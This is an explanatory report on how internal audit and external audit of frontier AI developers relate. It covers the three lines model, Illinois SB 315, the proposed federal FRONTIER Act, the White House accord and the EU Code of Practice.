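# Internal audit and external audit of AI developers: how the two should relate

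## What internal and external audits are, and to whom each answers

An audit is a systematic, evidence-based check of whether an organisation's records, activities or claims meet a stated standard. An internal audit team does this for the company's own board of directors. An external auditor is a separate organisation that reaches its own conclusion, usually for readers outside the company, such as investors, customers and regulators. Both kinds of audit are routine in finance, where an accounting firm like KPMG or EY checks whether a company has drawn up its accounts by a recognised standard, and an internal team examines how the company manages its risks.

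Neither internal nor external audit is routine yet among developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others have each published a frontier AI framework, also called a safety framework, which describes how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risks, such as those from biological weapons, large cyberattacks or the loss of control over a model. Twelve companies had published one as of May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025). The staff who carry out a framework know whether the company follows it, but customers and governments don't, and often neither do the company's directors or most of its employees.

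Laws, bills and voluntary agreements of 2025 and 2026 increasingly rely on outside auditors to close this gap. The companies already check themselves, some more thoroughly than others, so someone has to decide whether internal audit should provide input to the external audit, run alongside it or be replaced by it.

### The three lines inside a company

The three lines model is the usual way to describe who checks what inside a company. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the international professional body that writes the standards for internal auditing, published the first version in 2013, revised it in 2020 and replaced it in July 2026.

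Suppose an AI developer promises in its framework to scan conversations with its models for attempts to get help with biological weapons, and to send every suspicious one to a human reviewer within a day. The engineers who build, run and repair the monitoring system are the first line. They and their managers are responsible for the risk, and they remain responsible even when others later check their work.

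The compliance function is the second line. Its staff monitor day to day whether the company follows laws and its own policies, and they report to management. Each month they check whether the monitoring system covers every product and whether the reviewers are meeting the one-day limit. When they find a problem, they tell the managers responsible.

Internal audit, the third line, tests whether the first two lines work. Its staff might send harmful test messages through a live product to see whether the alarms go off. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists usage monitoring, access controls and incident response among the systems such a team could examine. The auditors would also repeat the compliance team's last few monthly checks from the raw records. If the compliance team got its list of products from engineers who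 forgot to add a new coding tool, its checks would have found no problems while the tool ran unmonitored. Internal audit reports such findings to the board.

The second and third lines differ in their distance from management, though they may employ equally able people and even run similar tests. The IIA accepts that a chief compliance officer may report directly to the board, and notes that statute requires this in some regulated financial firms. It still holds that second-line roles are "never fully independent from management, regardless of reporting lines and accountabilities", because the support and challenge they provide are part of how managers make decisions.

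Rules protect internal audit's independence. The IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) give the board the power to approve the appointment and removal of the chief audit executive, who heads internal audit, as well as the team's budget and plan of work. The auditors must have unrestricted access to the data, records, people and premises they need. They may not audit their own work. If the chief audit executive temporarily takes charge of, say, designing an incident-response plan, an independent third party must check that area during the assignment and for 12 months afterwards. At least once every five years, a qualified independent assessor must examine internal audit itself and report the complete results directly to the board.

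Internal audit gives the board a way to check what executives tell it. Schuett (2024), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, points out that non-executive directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, and that executives may tell them what they think the directors want to hear. A chief risk officer, the senior executive in charge of risk management, can report that the risk from a new model is low. The chief audit executive tells the board how far to trust that report, and might warn, for example, that the method behind the estimate is flawed.

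This independence is only from management, since internal auditors work for the company whose conduct they examine. The chief audit executive often reports to the chief executive for administrative purposes and has their pay handled by management, with input from the board. Internal auditors' independence therefore depends heavily on whether directors use their powers. Schuett ranks outside auditors and government supervisors as more independent than internal auditors.

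The lines are also harder to separate in practice than in the model. The IIA intends them as roles, and one team can hold more than one. In *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, the risk-management commentator Norman Marks objects that the 2026 wording, under which the second line provides "specialized expertise, support, monitoring, and challenge", fits half the company. For instance, an information security team designs and runs its own controls and also challenges other people's. At an AI developer, that would be the team guarding the model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Marks has a point about the border between the first two lines, but the border that matters most for auditing, between internal audit and management, is less vague. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, says the new text keeps the core structure, with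 internal audit reporting to the board and making no management decisions.

Not every company has an internal audit function. The IIA's *Statements of Position* describe internal audit as a leading practice that is not compulsory for all organisations. Schuett found no sign in public information that frontier AI developers had set up an internal audit function, appointed a chief risk officer or formed a board committee on risk. He acknowledged that they might have such structures under other names or might not have announced them.

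### What makes an audit external

Some of the confusion in this field comes from two uses of the term "internal audit". As Schuett explains, people outside corporate governance often use it for any check a company makes of itself, including a research team's tests of its own model. In the stricter sense, which is the one that matters for how internal and external audit relate, it means only the function that reports to the board, so a developer can test its models exhaustively and still have no internal audit.

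The word "external" can also mislead, because a company can buy internal audit from an outside firm. The IIA's *Glossary Comparison* (2024) defines this as outsourcing, or cosourcing if the company buys in only part of the work, and the IIA's standards apply to contractors and employees alike. Suppose the developer in the example hires an accounting firm to repeat the compliance team's monthly checks, as part of the internal audit plan that the board approved. This is still internal audit, because the firm's conclusion serves the board and nobody else is entitled to see it. If a regulator or a group of customers needed a conclusion of its own to rely on, the same firm could do very similar tests as an external auditor, though it could hardly do both jobs for one developer without auditing its own work.

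Schuett notes that some researchers classify auditors by whether they have a contract with the company, rather than by whom their work serves. On that view METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own and has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, would count as an internal auditor. Schuett treats METR as external, though METR itself does not claim to be an auditor. The contract is relevant because a paying client has influence, but using it to define internal audit would make nearly every financial audit in the world internal.

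*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes what an external audit of an AI developer should contain. An outside party would verify the developer's claims about safety and security, and assess its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks would require deep and secure access to non-public information. Such audits barely exist yet, and the paper observes that when developers now let outsiders see non-public material, they mostly do so under individually negotiated contracts and have considerable influence over the timing, the scope and what the assessor may publish.

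Outside work on AI models so far has consisted mostly of evaluations, which test what a model can do, how it behaves or how well a safeguard works. Brundage and colleagues also use the word for the study of whole organisations, but the narrower meaning helps distinguish a test from an audit that may use its results. If an evaluator sends 1,000 dangerous requests through a developer's monitoring system and it catches 950, the result is useful, but it does not show that the new coding tool runs without the system, or that the human reviewers are three weeks behind. An auditor would treat the result as one piece of evidence and also examine product lists, staffing records and the minutes of the meeting that approved the tool's release. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an assessor draws a conclusion about the whole after examining one component in isolation. Assurance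 is a conclusion, backed by evidence, for someone who did not do the checking. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues saw little evidence that outside assurance extended beyond particular models and security certificates to a developer's governance or its compliance with its own framework.

### Compliance and adequacy

Both internal and external auditors need a standard to audit against. A compliance review checks whether a developer followed its own framework, while an adequacy review judges whether the framework, if followed, would keep risk acceptably low. If the developer in the earlier example always kept its promise of human review within a day, a compliance review would find nothing wrong. An adequacy review might still find the framework inadequate, because a user could get everything they wanted within a day, or because the monitoring system may be poor at spotting dangerous requests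 in languages other than English.

Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance with a framework from the framework's adequacy, and write about compliance. They define adequacy to include both the framework's text and how the company puts it into practice. A company can do well on either measure and badly on the other. A developer with strict rules may breach them in small ways and still run less risk than a competitor that faithfully follows lax ones. A clean compliance review therefore does not show how large the risk is.

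Compliance is easier to assess because the company has already set the standard, but it still takes judgement, since a framework is not written as a checklist. Homewood and colleagues describe how a reviewer could translate a framework into specific controls and check whether each is in place, or into a set of processes and rate how mature each is. They prefer "review" for checks against standards that a company has set itself, and associate "audit" with legal obligations, more formal procedure and a higher level of assurance. Other writers use "audit" more broadly. Brundage and colleagues, for example, want auditors to measure a developer against its own policies, regulation and industry best practice.

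### Who answers to whom

The table shows the usual arrangement for four kinds of checker. The internal audit entries follow the IIA's standards, which a given company may not have adopted. The external audit entries describe voluntary engagements with AI developers and proposals for them, and a law could change any of these entries. Government inspectors get their powers from statute, so their row gives only the common pattern.

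| | Who appoints it | Who pays | What it may see | Who reads the report | What happens after a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Compliance function** | Management | The company, from management's budget | What management opens to it | Management, sometimes also the board | Management decides what to fix |
| **Internal audit** | The board approves the appointment and removal of its head | The company, from a budget the board approves | All records, staff and premises it needs | The board and senior management | Management responds; the board can step in if the two disagree |
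| **External audit** | Usually the company | Usually the company | What the contract or a law grants | The board and executives in full, regulators in some cases, the public in summary or not at all | Depends on the contract or the law: from no consequence to a delayed release |
| **Government inspector** | A public agency | Taxpayers, or the industry through fees | What statute allows it to demand | The agency, and others where the law provides for it | Orders, fines or other penalties set by law |

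The company pays in three of the four rows, so the source of the money does not by itself separate internal auditors from external ones. Who appoints the auditor and who reads the findings distinguish them better. An internal auditor whom management wants to silence can go to the board, but the reporting line ends there, even if the board also prefers silence. An external auditor's findings can reach more people, but only those the terms of the engagement allow. Homewood and colleagues list several options for voluntary reviews, including disclosing nothing, disclosing only that a review took place, and publishing a detailed report with follow-up actions. Brundage and colleagues would give the full text to boards and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while outsiders would get a summary or a redacted version.

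The consequences of a finding, shown in the last column, vary most. When the chief audit executive and senior managers disagree over a finding, the IIA's standards require the chief audit executive to present the facts to the board, which then considers whether to intervene. The consequences of an external compliance review vary more widely. In the least demanding scheme that Homewood and colleagues outline, a finding of noncompliance causes no delay, while in the most demanding, the developer delays certain steps in development or deployment until it complies in key areas. An inspector with the power to issue orders can do so without the company's agreement.

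### Reliance, replacement and responsibility

Debates about how internal and external audit should relate tend to run together three matters that have separate answers.

One is reliance: may the outsider use the insider's work? Say internal audit tested the monitoring of 40 products last quarter. An external auditor who wants to know whether the monitoring is complete could accept those tests as evidence, repeat a few of them, or ignore them and start afresh. (Reliance can also run the other way. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) quotes the rule that chief audit executives must coordinate with other assurance providers, external ones included, and consider relying on their work.)

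A separate question is whether an external audit can replace internal audit. If it could, a developer with a clean external audit would not need an internal audit function, or a board could stop asking its own auditors about anything the external auditors had covered. Brundage and colleagues hold that external auditing complements a company's internal safety practices and does not replace them. A company that wanted to save money might disagree, particularly if the law required only the external audit.

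Internal audit and the external auditor could both wrongly report that the monitoring works, and the unlisted coding tool could then help someone build a weapon. Under the three lines model, management is responsible for managing the risk, and the board is accountable to the company's stakeholders for oversight. That settles who answers for the risk, but not who answers for the false assurance, or to whom. The chief audit executive could lose their job, and the outside firm could be sued, lose its licence or face no consequence at all.

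Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. An external auditor could use internal audit's tests and still bear full responsibility for the conclusion, and a law could forbid any use of internal audit's tests and still leave nobody liable for a mistaken verdict. People disagree on these questions. Some would build on internal audit, some would make external audit the main check, and others would have external auditors draw on internal audit's work.

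## What American laws, bills and the White House accord require of each

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require frontier AI developers to hire an outside auditor. A bill in Congress would create a similar duty nationwide and add a stricter one for the largest companies. In September, six companies promised at the White House to accept both internal and external checks. Of the three, only the White House accord mentions internal auditors, and it doesn't define them.

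### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) singles out the yearly independent audit as a significant step beyond the earlier California and New York laws. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

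The duty applies to "large frontier developers". The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version from before final passage, defines these as companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A company that first meets both criteria after the start of 2028 has 90 days before the duty applies.

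The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the results. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm that has brought in such specialists could qualify, and so could a small technical organisation that knows how to run an audit. No state agency licenses auditors or approves the choice. The text does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a firm could audit controls it had earlier been paid to help design.

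The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act's safety and reporting duties. A large developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model, and, normally every three months, send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including risk thresholds, mitigations, cybersecurity, the use of third parties and internal governance, but the developer decides what to promise on each.

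This makes the Illinois audit a compliance review. If the developer in the earlier example fell three weeks behind on the human reviews it had promised within a day, the auditor would have to report a material deviation but would not have to assess whether a day is short enough.

The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements to the policies and processes meant to ensure compliance. It must name the people who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest and the auditor's procedures for managing them, and describe the methods and kinds of information used to reach the findings. The lead auditor must sign it.

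It must also contain a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff are in charge of carrying out the framework and have the power to do so. This is the closest the act comes to internal audit. But senior staff who implement a framework are part of management, and the act does not require a team that is independent of them. An external auditor who found no such team could presumably report a weakness in the controls, but the lack of a team would be a breach only if the developer had promised one in its framework.

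The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for this work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may restrict copying and note-taking, or require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must post a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. It may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but it must describe and justify the redactions. If state officials ask to see the report, the developer may redact that copy too. However, the act exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, which suggests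 that the drafters expected officials to obtain some. No provision requires the developer to give the report to its board, although it must share with its officers and directors, at least once a quarter, the concerns that employees raise through an anonymous internal channel.

The Illinois General Assembly capped the penalty at $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the attorney general can sue to collect it. A developer is liable if it fails to get an audit or fails to follow its own framework. An auditor who reports a deviation from the framework therefore gives the state evidence of a violation, unless the passage is redacted. Developers will have a reason to dispute what counts as "material" and to promise less in their frameworks, since vague promises are hard to break. They do not have to carry out the auditor's recommendations, but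 a developer that keeps breaking its framework risks the higher penalty.

### Disclosure without an audit in California and New York

Illinois built on California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and New York's RAISE Act, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, and its main addition was the audit. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois law closely follows the other two laws' definitions, thresholds and structure, and the three states now share a common model of regulation.

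Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a move from disclosure to independent verification. In California and New York, a large developer's published framework has to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and how its internal governance makes sure that staff carry out the framework. The developer has a lot of freedom in both. One company might describe a full internal audit function and yearly outside reviews, and another a single responsible executive and an occasional test by an outside evaluator. Both would have made the required disclosure without having to hire an auditor to check that it was true.

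New York has since amended the RAISE Act through bill S.8828, but did not add an audit requirement. When Levi and colleagues compared the three states' laws in July 2026, Illinois's was still the only one that required an audit.

### The FRONTIER Act's yearly compliance audit

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026, less than three weeks after Pritzker signed the Illinois law. It would apply nationwide and treat developers differently according to their size.

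The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same computing threshold as Illinois but adds a spending test. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. A "very large" developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. A heavily funded start-up with modest sales could fall under the federal audit but not the Illinois one, which tests revenue but not spending.

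Section 4(c) would require every large developer to hire a third party each year to audit its compliance with its own framework. Much of the wording matches the Illinois act. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, the fee may not depend on the results, and the auditor must have the same kind of demonstrated competence. The report's required contents are also nearly identical, including the detailed assessment of internal controls and the senior staff in charge of the framework.

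However, the federal auditor would see more. Illinois grants access to "materials", while the bill also lists records, personnel and systems, and requires timely access. In the running example, a federal auditor could interview the human reviewers and look at the monitoring system itself, while an Illinois auditor might have to argue that these count as materials. The developer could still impose the same kinds of security restrictions.

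The developer would also have less control over the standard it is audited against. The bill creates a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would set minimum requirements for frameworks and review them at least once a year. If the minimum is demanding, a developer could no longer make its audit easy by promising almost nothing. The federal audit is narrower than the Illinois one in that it covers only the framework, not the developer's other reporting duties.

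The developer would publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send the redacted version to the Under Secretary, the federal attorney general, and any state attorneys general who have opted in. The bill is unclear on whether the government gets the full text. One clause gives federal officials access to a redacted copy on request, while another requires developers who redact a publication to send the Under Secretary an unredacted one. Violations would cost up to $1 million each, and every day a violation continued would count as a new one.

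### Licensed verifiers for the largest developers

The bill's fifth section adds a second outside check for very large developers, on top of the yearly audit. Each would have to retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that the Under Secretary licenses. The developer would still choose its verifier, but only from those with a licence. People disagree about whether licensed private bodies are better suited to this work than government inspectors, but the bill does at least specify how they would operate.

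A verifier would carry out an adequacy review, assessing whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and response to detected risks achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", both for models on the market and for those the company uses internally. Unlike the yearly auditor, it would have to judge whether review within a day is fast enough. The bill defines mitigation as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Under that definition, a very useful model could pass with more remaining risk than a less useful one. Verifiers would therefore also need to estimate benefits, which is far from an auditor's usual work.

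To get a licence, an organisation would submit a plan describing its benchmarks and methods, how it would prescribe corrective action and check the results, how it would keep up with the technology, and the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. The Under Secretary would have to find that every element of the plan is adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry. Regulations would require verifiers to report their sources of funding.

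The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if the plan proved materially misleading, if the verifier departed from it in a way that seriously impaired its work, if it lost its independence or neglected its duties under the act, or if new technology made its methods obsolete. Probably the most important ground is that a verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified failed to reach acceptable levels of mitigation. In that case, it could keep the licence only by showing that it had already reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer's failure to act was to blame.

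This gives verifiers a strong reason to put problems in writing, even if the client is unhappy. It might also encourage them to report too much, because a long list of deficiencies could protect the licence later. But vague warnings would not be enough, because the verifier would need to have recommended a remedy that would have worked.

The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives lays out the reporting cycle in some detail:

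- The verifier reports at least every six months, and more often if it judges that the risks call for it. It submits each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer's managers cannot hold back an unwelcome one.
- Within 14 days, the developer tells the verifier in writing what it has done or intends to do about the recommendations.
- Within another seven days, the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
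- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary of the findings together with the verifier's opinion. It also publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

If new information overturns an earlier finding, the verifier has seven days to send a supplemental report to both the government and the developer, and the same exchange then follows on a shorter schedule. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example to reproduce a verifier's findings or to examine a company after a serious incident.

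Verifiers would have access on request to unredacted materials, records, staff and systems. The developer's security rules would have to be reasonable and narrowly tailored, and the verifier's report would describe any material limit on its access. The Under Secretary and the attorney general could read the full report on request and challenge excessive cuts in the public version.

Under the bill, a verifier that concluded a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The bill is weaker on less urgent problems. A developer could face fines for denying access or failing to respond to a report, but the list of violations does not include ignoring the verifier's recommendations. The Under Secretary's regulations might make some corrective action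 mandatory. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has promoted licensed verifiers, welcomed the bill but asked for more ways for government to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

The bill also partly settles who is accountable for false assurance. A licensed verifier would be immune from lawsuits over harm from the catastrophic risks of a model it had assessed, unless a plaintiff proved by clear and convincing evidence that the verifier's wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. A careless verifier could lose its licence but would owe the victims nothing. The yearly compliance auditor gets no such immunity, so it could be sued for carelessness, but the bill does not require it to hold a licence that could be revoked.

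None of this replaces the developer's own checks or requires an internal audit function. The framework would have to cover "internal governance practices", as in the state laws, and the auditor and the verifier would examine how the company governs itself. Neither has to report to the board. The verifier's report goes to the "developer", which in practice could mean whichever executive handles the contract.

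### Where the bill stands

The FRONTIER Act, if passed, would largely displace the state laws. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes a ban on new state obligations concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing and verification, and incident reporting. It names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the kind of statute the ban targets. Illinois's act already lets a developer comply by meeting a federal standard that the state has designated as equivalent, but only if that standard includes comparably strict independent audits.

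The bill looks unlikely to pass in 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that in mid-September it was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote in December as part of a larger package. No hearing or vote appears to have taken place by early December. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported on 1 December that it was still unclear what shape AI legislation would take. If the bill has not passed when the new Congress meets in January, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

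President Trump has opposed federal AI legislation. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes the voluntary agreement the White House reached with developers in September as a stopgap in the absence of such legislation.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Other executives, including Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence'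 accord*.

The signatories committed to four "layers of controls and audits". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the wording:

1. The company runs robust internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep its models from hacking other systems.
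2. An internal team makes sure that the "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the same controls are operating as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the teams that operate the controls and the internal and external auditors, receives reports from all of them, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they identify.

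Of the American texts, this one comes closest to the three lines model with an external audit added, and it is the only one that sends both internal and external findings to the board. A director on the committee could compare the two reports and ask, for example, why the internal team missed an unmonitored coding tool that the external auditor found.

The accord's internal team does not fit easily with the IIA's standards, under which management fixes problems and internal audit reports on whether it has. A team that must make sure the company fixes problems may end up managing the fixes, and it would then be checking its own work. The accord also has no rule on the team's independence or on who appoints its head. A company could meet the commitment with a compliance function that reports to the chief executive, although the reference to "internal" auditors suggests that the drafters intended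 something more independent.

The internal team and the external auditor also both check whether the controls work as intended, but neither has to judge whether the intended level of protection is good enough. If a company intends its monitoring to catch half of all dangerous requests, and the monitoring does, both could report success.

The accord is not legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding". National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord has no penalties, names no agency to supervise compliance and sets no technical standards for the audits. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) suggests that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might be able to enforce it by acting against companies that break a public promise. That may be optimistic, because when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse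 of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but, as Duball notes, not the FTC.

The Cato Institute asks who would decide whether controls are "robust" under the accord, and whether a favourable audit would protect a company from legal action. It sees an advantage in letting companies choose an unlicensed auditor, because this avoids the problems of government licensing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, regards the same freedom as a loophole, since the accord does not define who is qualified to do the assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore both keep the promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs an audit firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules on who may do them, but describes the gap accurately.

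The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the accord says it may make sense to turn the commitments into law later. So far, companies that want to do only the minimum can easily do so.

### Internal audit in the texts

The table compares what each text requires. For the accord, "yes" means a voluntary commitment by the six signatories.

| | Internal audit team | External audit | Board receives the findings | Publication of the findings |
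|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act** | No; the developer describes its internal governance | No; the developer describes its use of third parties | No | No audit report to publish |
| **Illinois SB 315** | No; the external auditor assesses internal controls | Yes, every year from 2028 | No | Summary and redacted report |
| **FRONTIER Act, large developers (bill)** | No; the external auditor assesses internal controls | Yes, every year, for compliance | No | Summary and redacted report |
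| **FRONTIER Act, very large developers (bill)** | No; the verifier assesses governance | Yes, the yearly audit plus a licensed verifier that reports at least every six months on adequacy | No | Summary and redacted report from each |
| **White House accord (voluntary)** | An internal team, with no rule on its independence | Yes, by an auditor or evaluator | Yes, an independent committee | No |

None of these texts specifies whether an external auditor may use internal audit's work. However, Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and the FRONTIER Act has a similar phrase. There are no settled standards for auditing AI developers, so an auditor in Illinois might follow those for financial audits, which let external auditors use internal auditors' work under certain conditions. The Under Secretary could decide the matter for licensed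 verifiers in the regulations on minimum requirements for assessments.

The FRONTIER Act's provision on subcontractors comes closest to an explicit rule. It would let a verifier pass parts of an assessment to a specialist organisation that meets the same conflict-of-interest requirements, while the verifier stayed fully responsible for the result. A developer's own internal audit team could hardly qualify. But the bill doesn't forbid the verifier from reading that team's test results as evidence, which is different from hiring the team to do part of the assessment.

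An Illinois auditor in 2028 could therefore decide for itself how far to rely on internal audit's tests. But it would have to describe its methods and the nature of the information it reviewed, so readers of the published report might be able to tell how far it had relied on those tests, unless the developer had redacted that part.

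## What European law and certification schemes require of each

European rules are more specific than American ones about a developer's internal checks, but they do not require a yearly outside audit of frontier developers. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, follows the pattern of EU product law. The maker checks the product against the legal requirements and signs a declaration. For some riskier products, a government-authorised outside body must first certify the product. The government itself rarely approves a product before it goes on sale, and regulators act afterwards if something is wrong.

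The AI Act treats the most capable general-purpose models separately from "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that ranks job applicants. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce its risks but does not need to have it certified. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the developer.

### Assurance to the board under the Code of Practice

The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. The duties are broad, so the EU commissioned the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which spells out one way to meet them. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of its safety and security chapter. Following the code does not conclusively prove compliance, and a developer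 that doesn't sign can try to comply in another way. Most of the relevant developers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

Under Commitment 8 of the Code, the developer promises to define who is responsible for systemic risk at every level of the company. This closely resembles the three lines model. Executives in charge of research and products own the risk. At least one other executive, who cannot also run research or products, supports and monitors risk management. A board committee or another independent body oversees all of this work. Someone must also give that body "internal and, as appropriate, external assurance about the adequacy" of the company's risk processes.

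The phrase "as appropriate" makes external assurance conditional, while internal assurance is always required. The Code does not require an internal audit function to provide the internal assurance. It lists internal audit functions and third-party auditors as possible holders of responsibility "if available". It presumes that a developer's arrangement is sufficient if a chief audit executive, a head of internal audit or a board sub-committee is responsible for assurance, supported by "an internal audit function, or equivalent". A developer can choose a different structure but would have to defend it to the AI Office. In small and mid-sized companies, the board can periodically assess the risk processes itself.

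Commitment 8 covers adequacy, which the Illinois audit leaves out. But an employee may give the assurance, and the Code does not require the company to show the conclusion to anyone beyond the board.

The Code also requires the developer to assess its own framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework has become inadequate or staff are not following it. The assessment combines a compliance review with an adequacy review. It must record any breaches and the reasons for them, and consider how the company expects to build and use its models over the next 12 months. The Code does not specify who should carry out the assessment, so the managers who wrote the framework could do it themselves. The developer must send the AI Office the unredacted framework and every update within five business days, but the provision that requires this does not mention the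 assessment.

### When outsiders must test a model

Before putting a model with systemic risk on the market, a signatory to the Code must have it tested by independent external evaluators as well as by its own staff. Appendix 3.5 allows two exceptions.

One is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 or have gone through the full risk assessment, with a report to the AI Office. The developer must know it well and have no reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model must then meet three conditions:

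- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm in question.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- No other known difference, such as weaker safeguards, would materially increase the risk.

A small, cheap model that performs no better than last year's flagship could qualify, but a new flagship normally couldn't because it would be more capable.

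The other exception applies when the developer looks for qualified evaluators and fails to appoint any. The developer must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. Because the developer judges the applicants' qualifications, one that did not want outside testing could set very strict requirements. It would have to justify the exception in its Model Report, the document on a model's risks that it gives the AI Office. But the report is due only when the model goes on the market, and the AI Office can allow up to 15 more business days if the developer provides an interim report. The AI Office might therefore learn of a weak justification only after the release.

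Under the Code, an evaluator is independent if it has no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer and reaches its conclusions free from the developer's control. This definition sets no limit on how much of an evaluator's income can come from one client. The AI Office is developing a system to score evaluators' qualifications and independence, and presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. The experts suggested changes to the criteria for financial and management independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October. The AI Office says its views may still change.

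These outside evaluations test a model rather than audit a company. The Model Report must include any available reports from the evaluators so that the AI Office can compare them with the company's own results. The evaluators keep control over the publication of their findings.

The Code calls for independent external validation of security measures "if internal expertise is inadequate". A developer with a strong security team could therefore argue that it needs no outside review, although even a strong team can overlook its own mistakes.

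### The AI Office's own powers

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can demand information, access to a model, or measures to reduce risk. It can also restrict a model's availability or order its withdrawal or recall. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

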